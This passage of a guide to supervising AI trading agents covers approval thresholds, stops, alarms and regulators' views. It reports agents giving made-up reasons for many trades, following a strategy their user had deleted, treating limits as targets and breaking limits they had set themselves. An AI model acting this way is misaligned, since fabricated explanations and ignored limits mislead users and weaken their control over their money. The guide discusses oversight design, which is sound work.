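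Written instructions were less reliable. In tests before the launch, some agents treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target rather than a maximum and kept trading to get back to it. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that moved $100 back and forth ten times would have spent roughly $40. In the same tests, agents justified 57% of their sales with rules they had made up. The researchers reduced this to 3% by rewriting the prompt.

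The problem returned during the contest. A follow-up paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports fabrication in 13.3% of trades, falling to 6.1% over the three weeks. These figures don't measure how many trades were unwanted, because a user might not have objected to a trade even if the agent made up its reason. But a user who reads only the agent's explanation could easily be misled about why it traded.

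The follow-up also covers a second group of 500 to 599 agents, which traded from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money. These agents could borrow to take larger positions, and when a user named an amount of borrowing, they tended to follow it closely. They did not adjust for market conditions. The typical position was five times the money behind it in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although prices in the most volatile swung almost six times as much, and forced closures of positions rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. An agent that follows an instruction to take positions of up to five times the stake may therefore take a tolerable risk in a calm month but a reckless one when prices swing more.

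One agent in this group opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. The deleted instruction seems to have remained in the agent's stored notes.

The two groups also handled conflicts between a user's settings in opposite ways. In DX Terminal Pro, the activity slider limited trading even when the written strategy called for it, while in the later group the written strategy often overrode the slider. A user who kept the same settings when moving from DX Terminal Pro to the later system could have ended up with much more trading.

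*FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents kept to limits they had set themselves. It gave agents based on ten models simulated accounts of $10,000 each and real market prices. In crypto trading, 97.35% of the agents' decisions had a valid format. Agents could also promise to keep a minimum share in cash or a maximum share in one asset, and software then checked the account. They kept 94.36% of these promises overall, but only 62.63% of those made alongside an order, compared with 97.56% of those made when they proposed no orders.

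An average that includes many idle turns makes an agent look more obedient than it is when it trades. The 62.63% figure is not an estimate of how often a live agent breaks its user's limits, because the promises were the agents' own and no real money was at stake. It is still a good reason to have something other than the agent enforce those limits.

Live contests are even weaker evidence of whether agents obey their users. In the first Alpha Arena contest, in autumn 2025, six models each traded crypto with $10,000 of real money. Their only goal was to maximise profit, according to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Four lost money, and GPT-5 finished last with $4,126, as ForkLog reports in *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. These results can't show whether the models would have followed a more cautious user's wishes. They are also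 weak evidence of skill. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found that in simulated trading on past prices, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

The rate of unwanted trades would be hard to measure because several different trades can fit the same instruction. Barton and colleagues replayed each recorded market situation three times and made the models pick a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%. A changed choice was not necessarily wrong. Researchers would probably have to ask users which trades they didn't want, and ask again later, once the users knew more.

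### Finding the worst trade each rule allows

A user can look for gaps before the agent starts by writing down the worst trade that each rule permits:

1. Take one rule, and imagine that someone who wants to harm the user picks the trades but has to obey the whole policy.
2. Write down the worst trade that person could make, including the amount, the price and the timing, and estimate the loss in dollars.
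3. Accept the loss, tighten the rule or add another.
4. After going through all the rules, work out the worst day and the worst month, since rules that look safe separately may not be safe together.

Take the $10,000 account, with a cap of $4,000 on the ether it holds, counted at cost, and the looser rules for sales:

| Rule | Worst trade it allows | Rough cost | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
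| Only ether and USDC, in two named pools | Selling $4,000 of ether for USDC, which then permanently loses 10% of its value | $400 | Stop trading if USDC moves more than 1% from a dollar |
| $500 per purchase | Buying just after someone finds a serious flaw in Ethereum | Up to $500 | None, if the user can accept the loss |
| $2,000 of purchases in 24 hours | Four purchases within minutes, during a 10% jump in price that then reverses | $180 | Wait at least four hours between purchases |
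| $4,000 of ether at cost | Buying the full $4,000 in little more than a day | Depends on the price afterwards | Buy at most $1,000 a week |
| Sales at up to 3% below the quoted price | Selling everything after a 20% fall, just before the price recovers | $900 | None, if a quick exit matters more |
| Expiry after 30 days | Buying on day 29, weeks after the user decided to save for a car | $500 tied up in ether | Expire every week unless the user renews |

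The test shows a mistake in the $4,000 cap. The user asked the agent to build up ether "over the next month", but the policy would let it make eight $500 purchases in about 24 hours. Without a weekly limit, the agent could spend the whole amount at a bad price.

The worst month is more surprising. Suppose the agent buys $4,000 of ether at 1% below the quoted value, ether falls 20%, and the agent sells at 3% below the quoted price:

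> money left = $4,000 × 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.97 = $3,073

The user has lost $927. But the $4,000 cap applies only to ether the account still holds, so after selling, the agent may buy again. If the price recovers and falls again, the agent can repeat the mistake until it reaches the $10,000 cap on the month's purchases. By then the user has lost about $2,320, even if ether ends the month at its starting price. If ether halved after each round of purchases, the loss would be about $5,200. The user had set the $4,000 cap to limit the loss to about $2,000 if ether halved.

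Also capping the month's purchases at $4,000 would reduce these losses to about $930 and $2,080. But an agent that sells early in the month may be unable to buy back in, even at an attractive price.

An agent can also keep all of these rules by never trading, which would leave the user with no ether at the end of the month. A minimum purchase would prevent this, but it could force the agent to buy when ether is expensive, so it is probably better for the user to check the account weekly.

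The test covers only the bad trades that somebody thinks of. A friend who doesn't share the user's assumptions or a language model with no access to the account may think of others.

A user who changes their mind should lower the enforced limits as well as rewrite the instructions. One user deleted the instructions for an old strategy, but the agent kept following it for three weeks.

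## Deciding which trades wait for a person's approval

No program could have detected that the ROAR user would object to buying more shares in a company with false accounts. The user could have refused only if the agent had asked before buying.

### Approval, delay and notice

Suppose the agent with the $10,000 crypto account wants to buy $500 of ether. If the user requires approval, the agent buys only if the user says yes. If the user only wants a chance to object, the agent announces the purchase, waits, say, ten minutes, and buys unless the user has objected. If the user only wants to be told, the agent buys first and reports the purchase afterwards.

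| | If the user doesn't answer | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the trade | No trade | The money in this trade | The user says yes without reading, or misses a trade they wanted |
| Delay with a chance to object | The trade goes ahead | The money in this trade, if the user sees the message in time | The user is asleep or busy |
| Notice after the trade | The trade has already happened | The money in later trades | The notice comes too late for a single large mistake |

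A push notification sent after a trade gives the user no control over that trade, because the order has already matched or a block already includes the transaction. If the agent bought ether, the user can sell it, but that is a new trade at a new price. With a pool fee of 0.3% each way, buying and selling $500 of ether costs about $3 even if the price hasn't moved. If the agent instead sent the $500 to a stranger, the user has nothing to sell. Notifications are still useful because a user who reads one may stop the agent before its next trade.

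Approval and delay differ mainly when the user doesn't respond, since a delayed trade then goes through and one that needs approval does not. Purchases should usually need approval, because without a response the money stays where it is. A delay is often better for sales into dollars or USDC, because requiring approval could leave a sleeping user holding a falling asset until morning.

### What the wait costs

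While the agent waits for an answer, the price moves. A rough formula gives the size of a typical move:

> typical move = annual volatility × √(waiting time / one year)

Volatility measures how widely an asset's returns vary. A typical move here means one standard deviation, and the actual move is smaller about two times in three. For an asset with 60% annual volatility and a wait of five minutes, or 300 of the year's 31,536,000 seconds:

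> 0.60 × √(300 / 31,536,000) = 0.00185, or about 0.19%

Because of the square root, a wait four times as long only doubles the typical move.

| Wait | Typical move | On a $500 trade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.03% | $0.17 |
| 5 minutes | 0.19% | $0.93 |
| 2 hours | 0.91% | $4.53 |
| 8 hours | 1.81% | $9.07 |

The formula assumes steady volatility, so it understates the moves in a panic.

Price changes during the wait for approval cost very little for someone who rebalances a portfolio once a month, because the price is about as likely to move in the user's favour as against it. On a $2,000 trade, a five-minute wait typically changes the result by less than $4 either way.

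The same wait would ruin an arbitrage, in which the agent buys on one exchange and sells at a slightly higher price on another. If the price gap is 0.05%, a typical price move exceeds it after about 22 seconds, and faster traders will probably have closed the gap long before then. Asking a person to approve such trades is pointless, so the user has to either allow them within caps or forbid them.

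Waiting is also expensive when the price is falling steadily. If ether is losing 10% a day and the agent waits eight hours for permission to sell $10,000 of it, the user loses about $345. Selling immediately at 3% below the quoted price would have cost $300.

A quote also goes out of date during a long wait. Over two hours, the price typically moves by nearly as much as the example policy's 1% price bound. The user should therefore approve a maximum price and an expiry time instead of a particular quote. For example, the user could approve buying $500 of ether at no more than $3,050 per ether within the next ten minutes. The agent can then fetch a fresh quote without asking again.

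### A rule for when to ask

Each request takes some of the user's attention and occasionally makes the agent miss a good trade. Asking is worthwhile if it saves more than that on average:

> trade size × chance the trade is unwanted × chance the user catches it × share of the money lost > cost of asking

Suppose one ether purchase in 50 is unwanted, the user would catch half of those if asked, and an unwanted purchase loses 20% of its value before the user gets out. Asking for approval then saves an average of 0.2% of the trade (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.20). If each request costs the user about $1 in time and missed trades, the agent should ask about purchases above $500.

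Trades that are hard to reverse lose a larger share of the money when they go wrong, and unfamiliar trades are more likely to be unwanted. Both lower the threshold. For a user whose policy allows transfers and new tokens, the results might look like this:

| Action | Chance it is unwanted | Share lost if it is | Ask above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying ether in the usual pool | 1 in 50 | 20% | $500 |
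| Sending money to an address used before | 1 in 50 | 100% | $100 |
| Buying a token for the first time | 1 in 5 | 50% | $20 |
| Sending money to a new address | 1 in 5 | 100% | $10 |

The probabilities are guesses, and a user with different guesses would get different amounts. The ranking is more reliable. The agent has more reason to ask before sending $50 to a stranger than before buying $400 of ether.

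Approval thresholds, like spending caps, do little if they apply only to single trades and not to the total. The user can require approval for any trade that would bring the agent's total purchases since the last approval above, say, $1,000. On a blockchain, the user can enforce this by giving the session key a $1,000 allowance and keeping the owner's key for anything more. The threshold only pauses a trade, like the soft blocks in ESMA's briefing, so the user still needs hard caps above it.

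At $100 each, the ROAR purchases would have fallen below almost any size threshold for approval, but they were unusual because the price kept falling. If the agent had been required to ask once ROAR was 20% below its price at the user's last approval, then with the price falling 5% a day, it would have asked on the fifth day, with $600 of the eventual $1,000 still unspent. The user would still have had to discover the false accounts, but the request would have given them a good reason to look.

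### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The rule assumes that the user catches half of the unwanted trades. That may be too optimistic, judging by what a professional trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary confirmed on 2 May 2022. The FCA, the UK markets regulator, describes the incident in its *Final Notice* (2024), which explains why it was fining the firm.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. A tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

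The trader checked the size but looked at only one figure. The price feed behind that figure had failed, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Some came from hard blocks, which stopped $248 billion of the orders. The trader overrode all the others at once without reading the full list. One of these was about the basket's total value but gave no figure because market data were missing. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last confirmation box that showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, or roughly 3,400 times the intended amount.

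Further checks stopped another $7 billion. An algorithm then began selling the rest in small pieces, on a schedule meant to last all day. Within seconds, Citigroup's systems produced 284 alerts about large incoming orders. The alerts could not block the orders, and the desk that received them was covering for absent colleagues and did not pass them on. A second monitoring team, whose software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, emailed the desk at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

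The trader was the first to find the mistake, when a risk screen at 9:07 showed a large and growing bet against European shares, the opposite of what the trader expected. The trader canceled the order at 9:10, after several attempts. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then and lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

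The slow selling schedule prevented more harm than the confirmation boxes. Less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm had been sold when the trader cancelled, partly because automatic controls had suspended most of the orders. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup had used one on its New York desk since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but had not added it in London.

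The trader was confirming an order they had typed themselves, so the case is weak evidence of how carefully people check an agent's requests. Someone seeing the order for the first time might have noticed the total, or might have trusted the computer even more. The case is better evidence about how to design warnings. A person shown a list of 711 messages is likely to dismiss them all, but a single line comparing the order with the trader's largest previous order would have been hard to miss.

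### The $50 million swap

Sometimes a single clear warning isn't enough either. In the AAVE swap of March 2026, the user accepted a warning of "High price impact (99.9%)" by ticking a box to agree that they might lose everything. According to The Block, Aave found from its records that the user did this on a phone.

After the user approved the order, a solver with a better route failed to execute the trade, but the worse result still met the order's terms. According to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, the user signed an order for at least 324.94 AAVE, and the swap delivered 327.24. The minimum the user had agreed to was terrible. A person's approval cannot replace a price limit based on the wider market, because the person may approve a bad price along with the trade.

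Three days after the swap, the user had apparently not contacted Aave or CoW Swap, so it was not known why they ticked the box. They may have misread the percentage, expected a better final price, or not read the warning.

In its review of the loss, CoW Swap called the checkbox "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M". Ticking a box takes the same effort whether the trade is for $50 or $50 million. For a large trade, the interface could instead ask the user to type the amount they expect to receive. At about $110 per AAVE, someone spending $50.4 million would expect roughly 458,000 tokens. The software could compare that number with the 329 in the quote and refuse the order. The interface should hide the quote until the user has typed an amount, so that they can't copy it from the screen.

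### Testing whether approval works

A high approval rate is hard to interpret on its own. A user who has approved 200 requests in a row may have an excellent agent, or may have stopped reading the requests. Not reading is the more likely explanation if the user typically answers within a second or two.

A user can estimate their chance of catching a bad trade by having a friend plant bad requests among the real ones. The friend might add a zero to an amount, change the token or set a price far below the market. The planted requests should look like the real ones, but the software must discard them even if the user approves them. If the user approves three out of ten planted requests, the chance of catching a bad trade to use in the rule above is about 0.7 for mistakes of that kind.

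A perfect score on ten requests is encouraging but not conclusive, because a user who misses one bad request in four would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The test also covers only mistakes that are visible in the request, and the false accounts at ROAR would not have been visible there.

An approval request should take the token, amount, price and destination from the broker or wallet that will carry out the trade. A persuasive explanation from the agent is a poor basis for approval, because some agents in the DX Terminal Pro contest justified their trades with rules they had made up. It also helps to show the agent's total purchases that week and the date the user last changed the instructions, which may remind the user of a plan they have since abandoned.

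If the user does badly on the test, more requests will probably make things worse. Lower caps and fewer, larger requests are a better remedy.

### Whether a person can approve everything

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". A human in the loop is a person whose decision the system needs before it can act. Breeden was discussing both trading and shopping agents, and suggested that they may need more sophisticated governance and accountability rules. She was mostly looking ahead, since she said trading firms for now use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research.

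Approving every trade is impractical when an agent trades often. The most active model in the Alpha Arena contest made about 140 trades per trading day. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take 70 minutes a day, at times the user could not choose, and few people would read the hundredth request as carefully as the first. But for a portfolio that needs six trades a month, approval takes only three minutes a month, so there is little reason to give it up.

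On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft guidance for banks and other financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft described AI agents as "a distinct challenge for human oversight", according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The FSB was concerned that an agent could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. The draft proposed that firms require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds.

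Breeden's objection to relying on a person for every action is compatible with the FSB's view that a person should be involved in the risky ones. The difficulty of stepping in quickly is a good argument for requiring approval, because staff who could never keep up with a running agent can still refuse a request while the agent waits for their answer.

The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, went further, calling for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval and for closer oversight of higher-risk uses, as reported in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. By that standard, an agent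 would need approval for more of its trades if a language model chose them than if they followed a fixed rule the user had tested on past prices.

The FSB's guidance is not binding, and it is written for institutions whose staff can monitor trades in shifts. A request that reaches a private user at 3 a.m. will either wait until morning or get a careless answer. For such a user, approval is best kept for purchases and transfers that can wait overnight, with sales allowed to run without it, under caps or after a delay.

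By default, Robinhood Agents asks the customer to approve every trade, which is a sensible start for a new agent that trades a few times a week. If the agent later trades all day, the customer may get tired of the requests and switch them off, for $5,000 orders as well as $20 ones. A dollar threshold would let the customer stop approving small trades but still approve large ones.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion from its draft that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". Its final guidance warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A good year is a weaker reason to stop checking an agent's orders than an employee's. An agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, as the FSB points out in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).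 After any such change, or a switch to a new model, the user could go back to approving every purchase for the next ten trades before relaxing the threshold again.

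## Setting automatic stops and alarms

An automatic stop is a rule that halts trading whenever a measurement crosses a threshold. Unlike an approval request, it works while the user is asleep. After a stop, the agent can't trade again until the user, or a rule the user has set, lets it restart, whereas a cap blocks only one order and leaves the agent free to try another.

### Six stops for a small account

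The $10,000 crypto account could have these stops, all running outside the agent so that it can't switch them off:

| Stop | Trigger | Action | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from peak | The account falls too far below its highest value | Block purchases until the user restarts the agent | 8%, with a warning at 4% |
| Trade count | The agent trades, or breaks a limit, unusually often | Halt the agent and cancel its open orders | 10 trades in a day, or 5 rejected orders in an hour |
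| Price deviation | Two independent prices disagree, or the price jumps | Block all trades while the prices disagree; block purchases for an hour after a jump | A gap of 2%, or a move of 5% within an hour |
| Stale data | The latest price is too old or has stopped changing | Block all trades until fresh prices arrive | No new price for 2 minutes, or the same price for an hour |
| Lost contact | The user does not answer a daily message | Block purchases, allow sales | 36 hours without an answer |
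| Expiring authority | The user has not renewed the agent's key | The key stops working | 7 days for purchases, 14 for sales |

The 8% threshold is based on the account's worst month. The agent buys ether before a 20% fall, sells after it at a loss of about $930, and then does the same again. A stop at 8% of the account, or $800, prevents the agent from buying again after the first round. A stop at 10%, or $1,000, would let it start a second round, and the user might lose about $1,850 in total.

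A lower threshold would interrupt the agent more often. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) analyses hourly prices of three smaller crypto tokens, AAVE, ETC and SUI, from March 2024 to February 2026. The tokens were typically 6–9% below their highest price of the past week, and in one hour out of twenty they were at least 18–23% below it. An account with $4,000 in ether reaches the 8% stop when ether falls by about 20%. Ether is probably less volatile than these tokens, but the user should still expect the stop to trigger occasionally in an ordinary year.

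The user can still lose more than 8% with the stop in place. In one hour on 10 October 2025, the three tokens lost between 14% and 28% of their value. A 28% fall would cost the user about $1,100 on $4,000 of ether, and a stop that blocks purchases would only keep the agent from adding to the position. The program also has to adjust the peak for deposits and withdrawals, or a $1,000 withdrawal will trip the stop.

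An alarm on the number of trades is often more informative if it counts rejected orders rather than completed ones. A working agent takes its caps into account and rarely submits orders that exceed them, so five rejections in an hour suggest that it is making an error or that someone is testing what the wallet will sign. Once stopped, the agent should stay off until the user turns it back on, as with the execution throttles in the EU rules.

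A price stop that is too sensitive trips often enough to be a nuisance. AAVE moved by about 3% or more in roughly one hour out of fifty, so a stop at 3% would have tripped about every other day. A check that compares two price sources can have a tighter limit, because sound sources should agree even when the market is moving fast. A 2% limit would have caught Aave's price-feed error of March 2026, in which the feed valued one token only about 2.85% too low (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*).

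The price record that Aldridge and colleagues used has two gaps, of 11 and 20 hours, that affect all three tokens at once. If a live feed stopped like that, an agent could not use one token's price from that feed to check another's. About half of the hourly entries also show zero trading volume although prices were moving, so a fresh timestamp does not prove that a number is right. But no token's price stayed the same for a whole hour in nearly 52,000 hourly entries, so for a widely traded token, a price that hasn't changed in an hour almost certainly means the feed is broken.

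The lost-contact stop halts the agent after 36 hours without contact from the user, who may be ill, travelling or have lost their phone. At $2,000 of purchases a day, the agent could spend up to $3,000 in that time. A shorter limit would reduce this amount but would also halt the agent whenever the user spent a day offline. The agent can also lose its connection to the market, leaving open orders that nobody is managing. Some exchanges offer to cancel a customer's orders automatically when this happens.

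Expiring authority is the most dependable of the six because the account contract itself rejects an expired session key. The other five need a program to keep running and take the right action. Expiry works only if the user alone can renew the session key, using the owner's key, because automatic renewal would keep the agent's authority from lapsing.

### Alarms for trades that follow the policy

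Only the weekly renewal would have interrupted the ROAR purchases in a $10,000 account, because the agent made one trade a day at up-to-date prices and the shares had lost only about $200 by the tenth purchase. The user still believed the company's financial statements and would probably have renewed.

An alarm can use evidence that is too vague for a stop. A separate program, usually a second language model, checks whether the proposed trade fits the user's original instruction and the account's recent history. If the instruction was to build up ether "over the next month" and the agent is about to spend the last of its $4,000 on the second day, the program should flag the trade even though it is within the policy. The user should store the instruction where the agent can't edit it, and should not give the program the agent's explanation, which may be made up.

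A simpler alarm compares each trade with the agent's own written plan. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), a study by Hygentra, notes that models in the Alpha Arena contest sometimes contradicted their own plans. Hygentra measures whether agents follow their declared risk rules separately from whether they make money. An alarm should do the same, because unwanted trades can be profitable, and a user alerted only by losses would miss those trades.

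For a fixed instruction like the ROAR one, the user can count how often the trigger fires. Suppose ROAR had fallen by 2% or more on 12 days in the previous year, about once a month. Three such falls in a week would then be very unusual, and the alarm could hold the third purchase when the agent had spent only $200.

Unwanted trades are usually rare, which makes even a good detector produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 500 trades a day, one of which is unwanted. The detector catches 90% of unwanted trades and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

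> true alarms per day = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
>
> false alarms per day = 499 × 0.02 = about 10

The user gets about 11 false alarms for each true one. Checking them at two minutes each takes more than 20 minutes a day. A user who has dismissed the last ten alarms may well dismiss the true one.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common unwanted trades are:

| Unwanted trades | Share of alarms that are real |
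|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 8% |
| 1 in 50 | 48% |
| 1 in 5 | 92% |

The same detector is therefore much more useful for first purchases of unfamiliar tokens than for routine purchases of ether. A user can limit it to trades that are new in some way, such as those in a new token, of an unusual size or at an unusual hour.

A stricter threshold also helps, though it misses more unwanted trades. If the detector flagged only 0.2% of wanted trades and caught 60% of unwanted ones, the user would get one false alarm a day and fewer than two for each true alarm. Requiring two detectors to agree would work better still if their mistakes were unrelated. Together they would catch 81% of unwanted trades and raise a false alarm about once every five days. But language models tend to judge alike. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings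 of market sentiment, so two detectors built on such models would probably share many mistakes.

With so many false alarms, a single alarm should not halt the agent. It could instead hold the flagged trade for the user to review and let the others through, while three alarms within an hour could halt the agent. At 500 trades spread over 24 hours, chance alone would produce three false alarms in the same hour about once every five days. False alarms would cluster more in a turbulent market, when more trades look unusual.

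The 90% catch rate and 2% false-alarm rate are assumptions. A user can easily measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector over a month of trades they have already reviewed and accepted. The catch rate is harder to measure because it requires a collection of unwanted trades, and invented ones are likely to be more obvious than real ones.

### When a stop makes things worse

Many traders set stops that sell their holdings as well as block new purchases. A stop that sells everything after a fall protects the user if the price keeps falling, but locks in the loss if the price recovers. It also tends to sell when few people are buying. White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, describes a crash in which Bitcoin lost about 10% within minutes and the median token about 54%. During the crash, the volume of waiting orders on major exchanges fell by more than 80%.

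Thin trading adds little to the cost of a sale from a small account. Selling $4,000 of ether into the pool with 3,000,000 USDC normally returns 0.13% less than the quoted price. If the pool lost 80% of its assets, the shortfall would be 0.66%, or about $26. The larger danger is selling near the low. If ether falls 25% and then recovers half the loss, a user whose stop sold near the low loses $1,000 instead of the $500 they would have lost by holding. The looser sale rules for the example account, with a ten-minute wait and a price bound, would prevent some of these sales.

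Blocking trades can be just as harmful if the account has a loan. Suppose another user has $10,000 of ether as collateral, owes $7,000, and keeps $1,000 of USDC in reserve. The lender can sell the collateral if the loan exceeds 80% of the collateral's value, which happens once ether falls by 12.5%. The agent is supposed to repay $1,000 when the loan reaches 75% of the collateral's value, after ether has fallen by about 7%. Ether would then have to fall by 25% from its starting price before the lender could sell.

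This user's own money is $4,000, so a 10% loss-from-peak stop trips when ether falls by only 4%. If the stop blocks every transaction, the agent can't make the $1,000 repayment, and the user loses collateral that the repayment would have saved. The stop should therefore still let the agent repay loans and add collateral. This exception needs a cap and should cover only existing loans, so that a manipulated agent can't use it to move money elsewhere.

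At Moonwell, a DeFi lender, automatic sales continued after a pricing error while the repair had to wait. The error began when a change to Moonwell's price feeds took effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC on 15 February 2026, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*. One feed covered cbETH, a Coinbase token worth about 1.12 ether, or $2,200 at the time. The feed should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether, but the new configuration left out that step and valued the token at $1.12. Reviewers had missed the error, and 99.1% of votes had favoured the change.

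Bots acted in the same block. Lending contracts let anyone repay part of a loan that looks unsafe and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation. With cbETH priced at $1.12, a bot could repay about a dollar and receive a token worth $2,200. Bots took 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans not covered by collateral. The crypto exchange MEXC reported that a later recovery plan listed about 181 borrowers with net losses totaling some $2.68 million.

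Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the false price within four minutes and cut the cap on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. That stopped people from borrowing the token cheaply, but the liquidations continued because liquidating a loan does not require borrowing cbETH. Correcting the price feed required a vote and a compulsory waiting period, which together took five days. Rekt's account is unclear about how much the bots took in the first four minutes, so it doesn't show how much a faster repair would have saved.

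Removing waiting periods would leave users no time to withdraw before a harmful change takes effect. Moonwell could have kept the delay for changes to its feeds and let a trusted person pause liquidations immediately. An automatic check could have acted even sooner by rejecting a price 99.9% below the previous one. But a lender that pauses liquidations for long in a real crash will be left with bad loans.

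A stop on a borrower's own agent would not have helped much at Moonwell. A price-deviation stop would have detected the false price, but the bots were already acting in the same block. A stop that blocked every transaction would also have prevented the agent from repaying the loan. Only a limit set beforehand, such as a cap on how much collateral the agent may leave with one lender, would have reduced the loss.

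### When many agents sell at once

A stop that is sensible for one user can cause trouble if thousands of accounts use the same one. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage a share of clients' money. Its price movements are drawn in random blocks from 33 years of real returns on 20 large US companies. Each agent assesses the stocks, adjusts its client's portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. Half the agents sell when volatility rises, and thirty per cent halve their holdings when the client's portfolio is 15% below its peak. The agents' trades move prices, which can set off more sales.

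Kohli finds that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents alone cause the market to fall by more than 0.6% when they manage 1% of it, 1.4% when they manage 5% and 2.2% when they manage 15%. At 5%, they cause about 1.8 times as much selling in the worst periods as older automated advisers that have the same views but review each client once a month, though this ratio is imprecise (±0.79).

In the simulation, market-wide selling comes from shared risk rules and immediate execution. Most agents also run on a few AI models. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and Kohli calculates that the views of clients' agents would be only about as varied as those of two independent investors. But these shared views mostly move money between stocks, so they crowd particular stocks without causing much selling of the whole market.

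Concentration matters far more when one provider's model goes wrong. If that provider's agents receive false bad news for five days, the market falls about 1% when the provider serves 80% of clients, and about 0.2% when it is one of ten equal providers.

Kohli tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the worst market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
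| Random noise in each agent's views | No improvement; 12% worse with the most noise |
| Spreading trades over five days | 24% lower |
| Different risk thresholds for different clients | 52% lower |
| A cap on agents' combined trading on busy days | 27–59% lower |
| Five-day trades, varied thresholds and a moderate cap together | 63% lower |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. It also reduced the selling by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. But all 14 used the same basic model, in which agents follow fixed rules instead of running real language models, and no bargain hunters buy when prices fall. Kohli is an independent researcher, the paper is a preprint, and there isn't yet enough data on real agents' trades to check it. The results are better evidence of which remedies are worth testing than of how far a real market would fall.

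Kohli also added agents to real market histories, and the results suggest that automatic selling is most dangerous in a fast crash. In 2020 the market fell by about 40%, and agents controlling 10% of it deepened the fall by another 8.6 percentage points. In the slower 2008 crash, the final low was 1.5 points higher with the agents than without them, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

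When every simulated agent had a stop based on losses, like the first one in the table for the small account, spreading trades over five days reduced the selling by 34%. Varying the thresholds reduced it by 8%, which could be chance. This matters for a broker that gives 200,000 customers the same default stop, but not for a single user with $4,000 of ether, whose sale hardly affects the market. A stop that only blocks purchases adds no selling, although many such stops at once would leave fewer buyers.

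*Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows mathematically that agents can each pass an individual audit and still together make the market fragile if they respond to the same events.

An alarm for such trouble might flag the wrong agent if it measures only volatility. Aldridge and colleagues trained simulated agents to seek steady returns, to trade rapidly like manipulators, or to follow the crowd. The agents trained for steadiness had the most volatile returns, but the manipulators' periods of heavy losses lasted longest. They trained each version only once in this pilot, and because the agents never traded with one another, it offers no evidence about how trouble spreads.

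### The Bank of England and market-wide stops

A user's stop can't respond to a fault that affects thousands of other people's agents, which is why the Bank of England has been considering stops for whole markets. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that trading models could be unpredictable and that a model built only to maximise profit could collude or destabilise markets (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). In October 2025, he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In January 2026, MPs criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*).

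In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said simulations could explore guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading market-wide. She said the simulations could also explore building public policy goals into agents' objectives. The Bank is running such simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank under the name Project Logos.

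*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported on 30 September that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wanted a kill switch without waiting for new rules. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

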